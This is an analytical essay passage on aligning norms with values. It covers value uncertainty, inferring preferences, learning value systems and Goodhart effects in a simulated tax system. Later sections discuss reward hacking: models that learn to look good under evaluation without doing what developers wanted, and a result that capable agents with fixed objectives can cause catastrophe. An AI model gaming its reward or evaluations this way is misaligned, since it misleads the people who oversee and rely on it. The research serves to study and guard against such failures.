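Norm A scores higher than norm B under the more likely meaning, 0.8 to 0.5. But its expected score is only 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (−0.9) = 0.12, while norm B's is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.46, because norm A is slightly better if the operator has guessed the meaning correctly and much worse if she hasn't. She would have to be more than about 81% sure of the first meaning for norm A to be the better choice.

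She could also ask the members. If they answered clearly, she would choose A in one case and B in the other, for an expected score of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. Asking could therefore raise her expected score by up to 0.18. An operator who had entered "balanced give and take" as the definition of fairness would have seen only the scores 0.8 and 0.5, with no sign that there was anything to ask.

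Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, make a similar case for robots that learn from people's corrections. They argue that a robot should estimate the most likely preferences and also use its uncertainty about them when deciding what to do. They report that this leads to faster learning.

Because the formula is a weighted sum, a designer can average the candidate functions and run Montes and Sierra's method unchanged on the result. This assumes that a grade of 0.5 means the same thing under every candidate. A more serious limit is that the sum includes only the candidates someone thought of. If the community means something else by fairness, that meaning has a probability of zero, and evidence about the listed candidates cannot raise it.

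### What behaviour leaves open

Probabilities over candidate values have to come from evidence, which in Russell's scheme is behaviour. But different values can led to the same behaviour. A patient might turn down an operation that would probably lengthen her life. She may be choosing well because she cares more about independence than about living longer, or she may care most about living longer and be choosing badly because surgery frightens her. An observer who sees only the refusal can't tell which.

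Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is quite general. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. Thus p(R) = π, where π is the person's complete pattern of behaviour. They generously assume that the observer knows π perfectly and so can predict everything the person will do.

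For any reward function at all, some planner produces exactly this behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner could ignore the reward and always output π. Three other explanations fit just as well:

- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else.
- She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.
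- Her true reward is the exact opposite of the one we would naturally infer, and her planner is reversed as well, so the two reversals cancel.

More data cannot separate these explanations, because they all predict the same behaviour. This makes the problem worse than the familiar ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning. Some of those are harmless, such as adding a constant to every reward, which doesn't change a person's choices. Researchers can remove some others by observing a fully rational agent in enough different environments.

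Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and reward together. The first two explanations in the list are among the shortest, because a programmer can build them from the behaviour with a few extra instructions. The reversed explanation is about as long as the sensible one. A realistic account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results about the degenerate explanations, assuming a reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture, with supporting arguments, that realistic accounts are longer.

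If we assume nothing about the planner, then whatever a machine does, some reward function compatible with the evidence makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. An observer might assume, for example, that patients choose better when they are calm and well informed. Asking a patient what she wants provides useful evidence, but the observer must still assume something about when people describe their wishes accurately. The result shows that machines cannot learn values from behaviour alone. They may still be able to learn them if somebody supplies the assumptions.

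Joar Skalse and colleagues have studied what remains uncertain once a researcher has made such an assumption. Suppose one driver gets 5 points of reward for entering a market square and loses 5 for leaving it, while another doesn't care about the square. On any trip that starts and ends elsewhere, the points cancel and both drivers take the same route. If the city then requires visitors to park in the square and walk, the first driver is 5 points better off and the second is not. A learner that inferred the drivers' values from ordinary trips could not predict this difference, although an alignment score is meant to predict the effect of a new norm.

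The assumption about behaviour can also be wrong. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of human behaviour are wrong in most applications, and sets out to determine exactly which errors each model can tolerate. Their later *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* concludes that even a very mild error can make the inferred reward badly wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats both problems together.

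### Learning value systems from preferences

Multiagent researchers have begun to learn values too. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) used data from 388 Swiss rail travellers, who each chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the time between trains). The researchers assumed that the values guiding these choices were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

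Their method learns one grounding for each value, shared by the whole society, and sorts the travellers into groups, each with its own weights for how much each value matters. A neural network computes the groundings. The algorithm alternates between assigning each traveller to the group whose weights best predict their choices and adjusting the network and the weights.

With a single group, the model agreed with 80.7% of the choices. With three groups, it agreed with 84.5%:

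| Average group size | Main weights | Who is overrepresented |
|---|---|---|
| 262 | Comfort 0.92 | No strong pattern |
| 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | Business travellers |
| 38 | Cost 0.89 | People on shopping trips |

The algorithm was not given the purpose of the trips, so it is encouraging that business travellers turned up in the group that cares about time. A single average for the whole society would have hidden this difference between groups.

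The results are weaker evidence of what the values mean to travellers. The model reproduced the value comparisons perfectly, but the travellers had never made those comparisons. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues constructed them from their own definitions, under which a route is more comfortable if it has both a shorter headway and fewer changes. This result therefore shows that the model learned the researchers' definition of comfort.

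In about 28% of cases, neither route was better on both counts, so the network could rate either one as more comfortable. In the single-group model, comfort received practically all the weight, and the researchers suspect that this leeway was the reason. If so, "comfort" partly means whatever helps to predict people's choices.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also trained a model without any named values, and it agreed with about 96% of the choices. Some of the gap may come from a flexible network fitting noise, but they conclude that the travellers' preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of a few simple values.

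In a simulation, researchers choose the agents' values, so they can check whether a learner infers them correctly. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated firefighters weigh professionalism against saving lives at all costs, and the method recovers their weights almost exactly. In a second simulation, drivers on part of Shanghai's road network weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. For a driver whose true weights are 0, 0.33 and 0.67, the method learns 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, yet it still predicts 95% of the driver's preferences between routes. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so researchers can't tell from these preferences which of the two the driver cares about.

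A new norm could break that connection. Suppose it improved sustainability by 4 units, reduced efficiency by 1 and left comfort unchanged. The true weights give −0.67, so the driver would oppose the norm, but the learned weights give about +0.14. A learner can therefore predict behaviour well under the current norms and still be wrong about whether people would welcome a new one.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* extends the work on groups to agents that make sequences of decisions. In its method, simulated agents repeatedly compare courses of action, both overall and by each value. On comparisons held back for testing, the method matched 97% of the preferences of 15 simulated firefighters and 91% of those of 28 simulated car drivers. An earlier method without this step matched 91.5% of the firefighters' preferences but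 produced incompetent behaviour. Agreement on a fixed set of comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a learned value is safe to act on.

The next table shows who supplies what in the different approaches.

| Approach | List of values | Meaning of each value | Importance of each value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serramia and colleagues, 2018 | The regulator | The regulator, through support rates | The regulator, through an ordering |
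| Osman and d'Inverno | Stakeholders | Engineers, through properties | Stakeholders |
| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | The researchers | Learned from comparisons that the researchers constructed | Learned from real choices |
| *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* | The researchers | Learned from simulated agents | Learned from simulated agents |
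| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | None | One overall reward, which the robot learns | Part of that reward |

The list of values is supplied as an input in all of the multiagent work here. Both 2026 papers treat finding the relevant values as a separate task, which other researchers approach through surveys, conversations with stakeholders and text analysis. The learning methods also assume that people largely agree on what each value means, and that a weighted sum describes how they trade values off. A weighted sum gives any two values a relative weight, even where a person would decline to rank them. The simulated agents are built to meet both assumptions, so the simulations cannot show whether real people do.

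### Institutions that state their values

Someone who defends the assumption that the values are known can point out that many systems do not serve humanity in general. A hospital, for example, has a legal mandate, professional codes and often a written statement of its values. Medical ethics has a standard list of principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives autonomy and beneficence as examples of values whose meaning people in the field effectively agree on. For public policy, Serramia and colleagues (2018) suggest that value preferences could come from the programme of an elected government.

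Stated values have an advantage over inferred ones. The hospital has committed itself to respecting patients' autonomy, so nobody has to guess whether patients value it from their refusal of an operation, and patients can hold the hospital to that commitment. Relying on the commitment is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, and it is a good one in a hospital because the institution has the authority to set its own rules and a patient who objects can complain or go to court.

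But such a statement usually only lists the values. A hospital can endorse both autonomy and beneficence without saying what to do about a confused patient who refuses treatment. The 2026 paper also asserts agreement on what the values mean without testing it, though it cites a study that consulted users to work out how to measure the four principles in healthcare. A government's programme has a similar gap. People vote for a whole programme, often because of one or two promises, so an election is weak evidence of how they would rank transparency against security.

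People also leave things out when they state their values. The single mothers' first list, for instance, did not include an even division of work, which they later adopted from another community.

The assumption of known values is therefore most reasonable where an institution has settled the hard cases as well as the principles, as the law often does for adults who refuse treatment. Elsewhere, a designer can at least score the norms under several definitions that the staff find plausible. It matters little which definition is right if the same norm scores highest under all of them. Otherwise, the designer knows to ask which definition is right before choosing a norm.

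## What happens when the alignment score is maximised

A designer can use an alignment score to measure proposed norms or to search for the norms that score highest. Sierra and colleagues define the score for the first purpose and list the second among their open questions, asking which subset of norms has the best alignment for a group. Montes and Sierra provide a working method for that search.

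A flawed grounding does more damage when a designer searches for the code with the highest score. Suppose the equality score is much too high for one tax code in a thousand. A designer who measures three codes will probably not include an overscored one, but a search through 50,000 codes will include about fifty, and one of them may well get the highest score because of the error. This is how Goodhart's law applies to alignment scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it".

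### The simulated tax system

The 200 agents in Montes and Sierra's simulation start with random amounts of wealth between 0 and 100. In every round, the program ranks them by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. The agents pay tax into a common fund, which grows by 5% and then goes back to them in full. The ten evaders try to avoid paying in every round, and the other 190 agents always pay.

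Four norms govern each round, with twelve numerical settings between them:

- The first sets a tax rate for each wealth group, from 0 to 100%.
- The second sets the share of the fund that each group gets back, which its members split equally.
- The third sets the chance of catching an evader in any given round, up to 50%.
- The fourth sets the fine that a caught evader pays on top of the tax.

As before, the equality grade depends on the Gini index and the fairness grade on the share of evaders in the poorest group.

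The search uses a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on breeding. It starts with 100 random sets of norms and scores each by simulating 500 paths of ten rounds and averaging the grades of the final states. To make new sets, it picks two sets at random, keeps the better one as a parent, finds a second parent in the same way, and blends the parents' settings. The five best sets survive unchanged into the next generation. The search ends when a set scores above 0.9, after 50 generations without improvement, or after 500 generations in total.

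Because of the 0.9 rule, the "optimal" norms for a single value are just the first good enough ones the search found, and better ones may exist. The side effects below therefore appeared under fairly mild optimisation.

Montes and Sierra ran the search for four targets: equality, fairness, a combined score, and the lower of the equality and fairness scores. The combined score multiplies the two grades and makes the result negative unless both are positive. These are the norms that won:

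| Target of the search | Tax rates, poorest to richest group (%) | Shares of the fund, poorest to richest group (%) | Chance of catching an evader | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% |
| Combined score | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% |
| Lower of the two scores | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45% | 85% |

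The next table shows how each set scores on both values, with the starting state for comparison.

| Target of the search | Equality | Fairness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms (starting state) | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Combined score | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

### What the winning norms did

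The equality norms tax every group at a moderate rate and return the money fairly evenly. In the sample run that Montes and Sierra plot, the law-abiding agents end up with similar wealth, but most of the evaders end up the richest in the society. A fairness score of −0.28 means that, on average, 36% of the evaders finish in the poorest group. Both results are possible because, when everyone else has nearly the same wealth, an evader who was caught recently drops to the bottom and one who has not been caught for a few rounds rises to the top.

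Under the fairness norms, evaders are caught about as often as under the equality norms and pay a slightly lower fine. But the fairness norms take around 70% of the wealth of the two richest groups, where successful evaders end up, and send most of it to the groups below, especially the middle one. They take almost nothing from the poorest group and give it almost nothing, so an evader who falls into it has little chance of getting out.

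By a rough calculation that ignores evasion, the first round of the fairness norms changes the average wealth of the five groups from about 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 to about 13, 54, 92, 54 and 44. The middle group becomes the richest, the richest becomes the second poorest, and the poorest gains 3. The poorest group, which is treated worst, always has 40 members. Since there are only ten evaders, at least 30 of those members pay their taxes, even when the fairness score is a perfect 1.

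Montes and Sierra themselves note that the equality norms enrich evaders and that the fairness norms impoverish many law-abiding citizens, most of whom end up in the lower half of the wealth range. In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (2021), their earlier paper on the same simulation, they admit that the rich evaders clearly go against "our sense of what a fair tax code should produce", although the fairness function does not capture this. They nevertheless call the scores above 0.9 "very satisfactory" in both papers.

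In the plotted run, the norms for the lower of the two scores also had an unintended effect. They split the society into two classes, one above and one below a wealth of 50, with all the evaders in the lower class. These norms impose the highest fine of the four sets, yet they score lower on fairness than the combined norms because the fairness function counts only evaders in the poorest fifth.

The combined score is also flawed, because it can fall when the grades for both values rise. Compared with the starting state, the equality norms raise the equality grade from 0.34 to 0.95 and the fairness grade from −0.59 to −0.28, but the combined score falls from −0.22 to −0.26. The score multiplies the two grades, and the fairness grade is usually negative under these norms, so a larger equality grade makes the product more negative.

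### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways optimising a proxy can go wrong, and three of them can occur in the tax simulation.

The simplest form of Goodhart's law is regressional Goodhart, which occurs whenever a proxy and a goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is probably not the best. In the simulation, the score is also an estimate from 500 random paths, so the search favours norms whose sampled paths happened to score well. With that many paths, luck probably adds no more than a few hundredths to the score.

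In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches unusual cases where the connection between proxy and goal no longer holds. Among real governments' tax codes, a lower Gini index may be a reasonable sign of a more equal society. But suppose a code took everything from everyone in every round, paid it back in equal shares, and caught half the evaders. All law-abiding agents would have the same wealth, and an evader would have a little under twice as much on average. The Gini index would be about 0.04 and the equality score about 0.91, high enough to stop the search. Total confiscation scores this well partly because the model does not require anyone to work.

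*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes causal Goodhart as changing a proxy in a way that has no causal effect on the goal. For example, if the authorities punish evaders, many evaders will be poor, so their poverty is evidence that the punishment works. But a norm that keeps everyone in the poorest group poor produces the same evidence without punishing anyone for evasion.

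The fourth mechanism is adversarial Goodhart, in which other people game the measure. It can't happen in this simulation because the evaders do not plan. Real evaders would quickly learn to keep their wealth out of whichever group pays 72%.

Whether optimisation becomes useless or harmful depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when increasing the measure further stops helping the goal, and strong when it damages the goal. They prove that long-tailed errors, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare, favour the strong version. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the error. These results describe the limit as the measure grows, so they do not carry over directly to a score that cannot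 exceed 1. A designer can still ask how wrong her grounding might be in the worst case, as well as on average.

### Checking the winners

Montes and Sierra offer two tools for examining the winning norms. The first is compatibility. Two values are compatible to degree d under a set of norms if both score at least d. For the equality norms, that degree is −0.28. The check works well here, because a designer who had looked only at the 0.95 for equality would learn from it that something was wrong with the treatment of evaders.

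It works because fairness was already on the list of values. No value on the list covers what happens to law-abiding people in the poorest group, so no score reflects it. The compatibility figures even make the fairness norms look good on this point, because equality rises from 0.34 to 0.60. Montes and Sierra found the damage by looking at a plot of individual agents.

The second tool is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the average of what they add across every order in which the members could join. Here the members are the four norms, and the winnings are the improvement over the starting state. For the fairness norms, the shares are 0.19 for the tax rates, 0.45 for redistribution, 0.46 for detection and 0.42 for fines. The two norms that apply to everyone, tax rates and redistribution, therefore account for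 0.64 of the total improvement of 1.52. A designer can see from this that a large part of the "punishment" consists of general economic policy.

For the equality norms, the tax rates get 0.50, and none of the other norms gets more than 0.07. Because redistribution gets only 0.03, Montes and Sierra conclude in the earlier paper that the Gini index falls mostly when taxes are collected, before the money is paid back. This is almost certainly wrong, because the index does not change when everyone loses the same percentage, and the equality norms tax all groups at similar rates. Calculated from the average wealth of each group, without the evaders, the Gini index starts at 0.32, is still 0.31 after the first tax collection, and falls to 0.21 once the agents get the fund back.

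The method gives redistribution so little credit because it "removes" a norm by replacing its settings with a baseline, and the baseline for redistribution is an equal split of the fund. Removing the norm therefore leaves a very egalitarian policy in place. A designer who took the 0.03 at face value could conclude that redistribution hardly matters and drop it, which would lose most of the equality she had gained.

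### Choosing the standard to suit the norms

In these searches, the values stay fixed while the norms change. The third open question in Sierra and colleagues' paper reverses this. It asks for the "optimal social preference aggregation function", defined as

f* = the function f in F that gives the highest Algn(N, V) when f combines the agents' preferences

The norms N are fixed here, and F is some set of candidate functions. Suppose F includes a function that returns 1 whatever the agents prefer. Every transition then gets a preference of 1, so the average is also 1, which is the highest value possible. This function would therefore be optimal even though it ignores people's preferences, and under it any set of norms would count as perfectly aligned, even one that everybody hates.

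Sierra and colleagues leave the question of what F contains to future work, so the obvious reply is that F should include only reasonable functions. The one desirable property they mention is that the result should not depend on whether one aggregates over people or over values first, and a function that always returns 1 also has this property.

A stronger requirement would be that the group's preference must lie between the lowest and highest individual preferences. This excludes the constant function, but the function with the highest alignment score is then the maximum, which gives each step the preference of whichever agent likes it most. If F contains only weighted averages with fixed weights, the highest-scoring function gives all the weight to the agent whom the norms already suit best.

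Choosing the weights that maximise the score can leave an exploited player out entirely. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma without tax from the earlier sections, suppose each player cares only about their own gain. The first player, who always cooperates, has a score of 0.19, and the second, who chooses at random, has 0.42. Equal weights give about 0.31. Maximising over the weights gives 0.42, because all the weight goes to the second player, who gets to exploit the first.

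A designer should therefore choose the aggregation function on independent grounds, such as treating people equally, before she looks at any scores.

### Objectives that leave something out

The tax simulation is one example of a problem that *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies more generally. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. A robot changes the world to increase a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

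Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase something in the proxy, and score higher.

This is not always a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which a bad result is guaranteed. For any level of utility, the set of states that are feasible and at least that good must be compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimising any proxy that leaves out at least one attribute eventually drives the person's utility below any given level, as long as some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Without compactness, there is no such guarantee.

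"Consequences of Misaligned AI" describes a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the proxy that the system maximises. As the system maximises this proxy, total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started. The same happens when the proxy contains any other pair of these attributes.

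The first theorem's prediction is false for the two values in the tax simulation. Norms optimised only for fairness should drive equality down to its minimum, but equality rises from 0.34 to 0.60. Norms optimised only for equality also raise fairness. The theorem's conditions fail because equality and fairness don't compete for one limited resource in this model, and the same taxes can improve both. The search also stops at 0.9 instead of continuing to the best possible score.

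The theorem describes the poorest group better. The groups compete for the common fund, and the fairness function does not count what law-abiding people receive. The fairness norms leave the poorest group 2% of the fund, which is close to the minimum of zero. In the model, the harm is limited because wealth cannot become negative. Real poverty can do much more harm, because people can lose their health or their home.

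An objective can also include everything that matters and still be too simple. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), Neth has suggested that such proxies deserve as much study as those that omit an attribute. The fairness function is partly like this, because it takes account of what happens to evaders, but too crudely to distinguish a penalty for evasion from general poverty.

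### Proxies that cannot be gamed

A designer might hope for a proxy that is simpler than her real goal but never contradicts it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigated when such proxies exist. They compare two reward functions over a set of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the reward functions rank in opposite orders:

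J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected total rewards of policy π under the first and second reward functions. The pair of functions is unhackable if no change of policy raises one expected reward while lowering the other, so improving the proxy can never make the true reward worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the owner's reward form an unhackable pair. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the opposite.

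Their main theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the current state and action. In this setting, if the set of policies contains an open set, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or treat them all as equally good. Roughly, a set is open if any small enough change to the action probabilities of a policy in the set gives another policy in the set. The set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, contains an open set. So does the set of nearly optimal policies, so a designer can't avoid the result by ignoring bad policies.

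The reason is that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Two such sums with different weights generally rise in different directions, so if the policy can be changed freely, some change will raise the first sum and lower the second.

If the set of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them lead to different behaviour, there is always an unhackable proxy that distinguishes between some policies without being equivalent to the true reward.

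Montes and Sierra's score is also a weighted sum, since it adds up each final state's grade multiplied by its probability. But the designer has only twelve settings and cannot adjust the probability of each final state separately, so the norms she can choose from do not form an open set in the required sense. The model also has infinitely many states because wealth is continuous. The main theorem therefore does not apply. The result for finite sets comes closer to applying, because the search tests only a finite number of norms. It suggests that some safe proxy exists for those norms, but gives no reason to think that the equality score is such a proxy.

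The equality score is a hackable proxy, at least for a designer whose real goal is the lower of the two scores. The equality norms have a higher equality score than the fairness norms (0.95 against 0.60), but they do worse on her real goal (−0.28 against 0.60). One pair ranked in opposite orders is enough to make the proxy hackable.

Skalse and colleagues say that this standard is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the standard rejects almost every proxy, and proposes starting from proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as current practice. In the version of this definition given in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference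 policy. With the starting state as the reference, the equality norms are therefore not a case of hacking. The lower of the two scores rose from −0.59 to −0.28, so even this designer is better off than she was without norms. However, she has a much better option that she would not find by maximising the equality score.

### Designers who look before they choose

Evidence from AI systems suggests that such failures can be hard to see. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes training large models on a proxy reward built from human ratings, labels from other AI systems or automatic checks. Early in training, a high proxy reward goes together with real quality. Later, when the proxy stops tracking quality, the model rarely fails completely, but learns to look good under evaluation without doing what its developers wanted. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*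 (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that most reported cases of reward hacking have been benign. But it proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed objective that depends only on outcomes will bring about a catastrophe. Montes and Sierra's score depends only on outcomes, but their genetic algorithm, which adjusts twelve numbers in a toy economy, is far too weak for this result to apply.

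The best reply to these worries is that designers can examine the highest-scoring norms before adopting them. Goodhart's law is most dangerous when someone sets a target and never revisits it. In the cycle Montes and Sierra describe, the designer runs the search, examines the result, reconsiders her norms and alignment functions, and searches again until she is satisfied.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give this reply some mathematical support. They show that a person who keeps updating the proxy can guarantee that the robot improves her situation, under four main conditions:

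- The robot never wastes resources, so whatever it takes from one attribute benefits another.
- The proxy always contains the attributes that matter most to her in the current state.
- The robot changes the world slowly enough for her to update the proxy before it is out of date.
- She can stop the robot or change its objective at any time.

Without the first condition, the only safe course is to switch the robot off immediately.

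Unlike this person, a designer of norms makes her mistakes in a simulation, so she can see the final state a bad tax code produces before anyone has to live under it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also proves, under its own assumptions, that feedback can make a proxy safe in the weaker sense above.

The second condition is the difficult one, because it requires her to know what matters most, knowledge that the grounding was supposed to contain. In the tax example, she would have to realise that the treatment of law-abiding poor people is now the most urgent problem, although none of her scores measures it. If she doesn't notice, the flaw can remain after every new search, since she only corrects what she objects to. Inspection also gets harder as the rules grow. Montes and Sierra found the combined norms the most difficult to interpret, even though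 these norms have only twelve settings.

Iteration is therefore a good defence against side effects that someone can recognise on sight, such as rich tax evaders. A designer can strengthen it by relying less on the exact score. She could search for twenty quite different tax codes that all score above 0.8 and show how each would affect a few individual agents, including a law-abiding one who starts with almost nothing. The people affected could then choose between the codes.

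## Zero points, units and what a score can be compared with

In the tax simulation, the equality norms score 0.95 for equality and the fairness norms score 0.93 for fairness. The kind of scale these scores are on determines whether we can conclude from them that the two tax codes do their jobs about equally well.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In the 1930s, a committee of British scientists debated for seven years whether sensations such as loudness can be measured, and never agreed. Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how much one can change the numbers without losing the information they represent.

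| Scale | Example | Permissible change | A statement that survives the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | Diamond is harder than quartz |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiply by a positive number, then add any number | It warmed up twice as much on Monday as on Tuesday |
| Ratio | Length | Multiply by a positive number | This table is twice as long as that one |

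A statement about measurements is meaningful, in the technical sense, if changing the scale in any permissible way doesn't change whether the statement is true. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" fails this test. It seems true when the temperature rises from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, but in Fahrenheit the same rise is from 50 to 68, which is not double.

Averaging grades requires at least an interval scale. Suppose norm 1 always leads to a state with grade 0.5, while norm 2 leads to grade 0.9 or grade 0 with equal probability. Norm 1 has the higher average, 0.5 to 0.45. If the designer cubes every grade, −1, 0 and 1 stay the same and all states keep their order, but norm 2 now has the higher average, about 0.36 to 0.13.

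Both versions satisfy Montes and Sierra's definition of a grading function, which specifies only what grades near −1, 0 and 1 mean. The definition doesn't require the step from 0.2 to 0.4 to equal the step from 0.6 to 0.8, but calculating an expected value assumes that they are equal.

Their fairness grade has equal steps in one respect, because it counts evaders. A score of 0.93 means that, on average, about 97% of the evaders finish in the poorest fifth. But a designer who reads the score as an average degree of fairness must also believe that moving the tenth evader into that group matters as much as moving the first. Narens (1981) notes that anyone who assumes a type of scale implicitly makes an empirical assumption about the thing measured.

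Stevens thought that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results, although the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Even if each value has an interval scale, we still have to choose where to put zero and how large to make the unit.

### Where zero lies

Before any norms apply, the simulated society scores 0.34 for equality and −0.59 for fairness. The fairness score means only that about a fifth of the evaders are in the poorest fifth of the population, as chance would produce, since the simulation assigns starting wealth at random. Nobody has collected any tax yet, so nobody has evaded any. By the definition, though, a clearly negative score means that the state opposes the value.

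The fairness grade is 0 when half of the evaders are in the poorest group, because Montes and Sierra rescale a share that runs from 0 to 1 to a range from −1 to 1. They don't argue that this point is neutral. In the same way, equality is "neutral" at a Gini index of 0.5.

This does no harm to rankings on fairness alone, because moving the zero changes every score by the same amount. It matters when the designer multiplies grades, as Montes and Sierra do for their combined score. If f and g are the grades for two values, and she shifts them by a and b, their product becomes

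(f + a)(g + b) = fg + bf + ag + ab

The last term is the same for every norm, but bf and ag are not, so the ranking can change.

The next table shows the combined score with three choices of zero. Montes and Sierra published the first column. The second moves the zero for fairness to the chance level, where one fifth of evaders are in the poorest group, and keeps the best grade at 1. The third grades both values from 0 to 1. The last two columns follow from the published averages, assuming the equality grade is positive on practically every path.

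| Target of the search | Published zero | Fairness zero at chance level | Both grades from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms (starting state) | −0.22 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Equality | −0.26 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Fairness | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Combined score | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

The flaw noted earlier, that the equality norms score lower than no norms, appears only with the published zero. The fairness norms tie with, lose to or narrowly beat the norms in the last row, depending on the column. The combined norms come first in every column, but a new search with a different zero might find other winners.

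Taking the lower of the two scores doesn't avoid the problem. The norms that Montes and Sierra found this way score 0.74 for both values, which they describe as promoting both equally. But 0.74 stands for a Gini index of 0.13 in one case and for 87% of evaders in the poorest fifth in the other. If the designer graded equality as 1 minus the Gini index, rather than 1 minus twice the index, and kept the fairness score the same, the lower score for these norms would still be 0.74. The lower score for the combined norms would be about 0.86, so they would now look like the better compromise.

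### How large a unit is

Moving a value's zero point does not affect how norms compare on their average scores, because the shift adds the same amount to every norm's average. Changing a value's unit can affect the comparison. For example, a designer could rescale one value so that every score for it doubles.

| | First value | Second value | Average | Average after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
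| Norm A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Norm B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Norm A has the higher average at first, but doubling the scores for the second value puts B ahead. Increasing them all by any factor greater than four thirds would do the same. The doubled scores are still between −1 and 1, so the change is consistent with that range as long as every state's original grade for the second value was between −0.5 and 0.5.

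If a designer took the arithmetic mean of the equality and fairness grades in the tax simulation, an option Sierra and colleagues mention, moving one more evader into the poorest fifth would count as much as lowering the Gini index by 0.1. That is a large reduction in inequality, since the index starts at 0.33. Few people would deliberately choose this weighting. It arises because there are ten evaders and both formulas double the quantity they measure.

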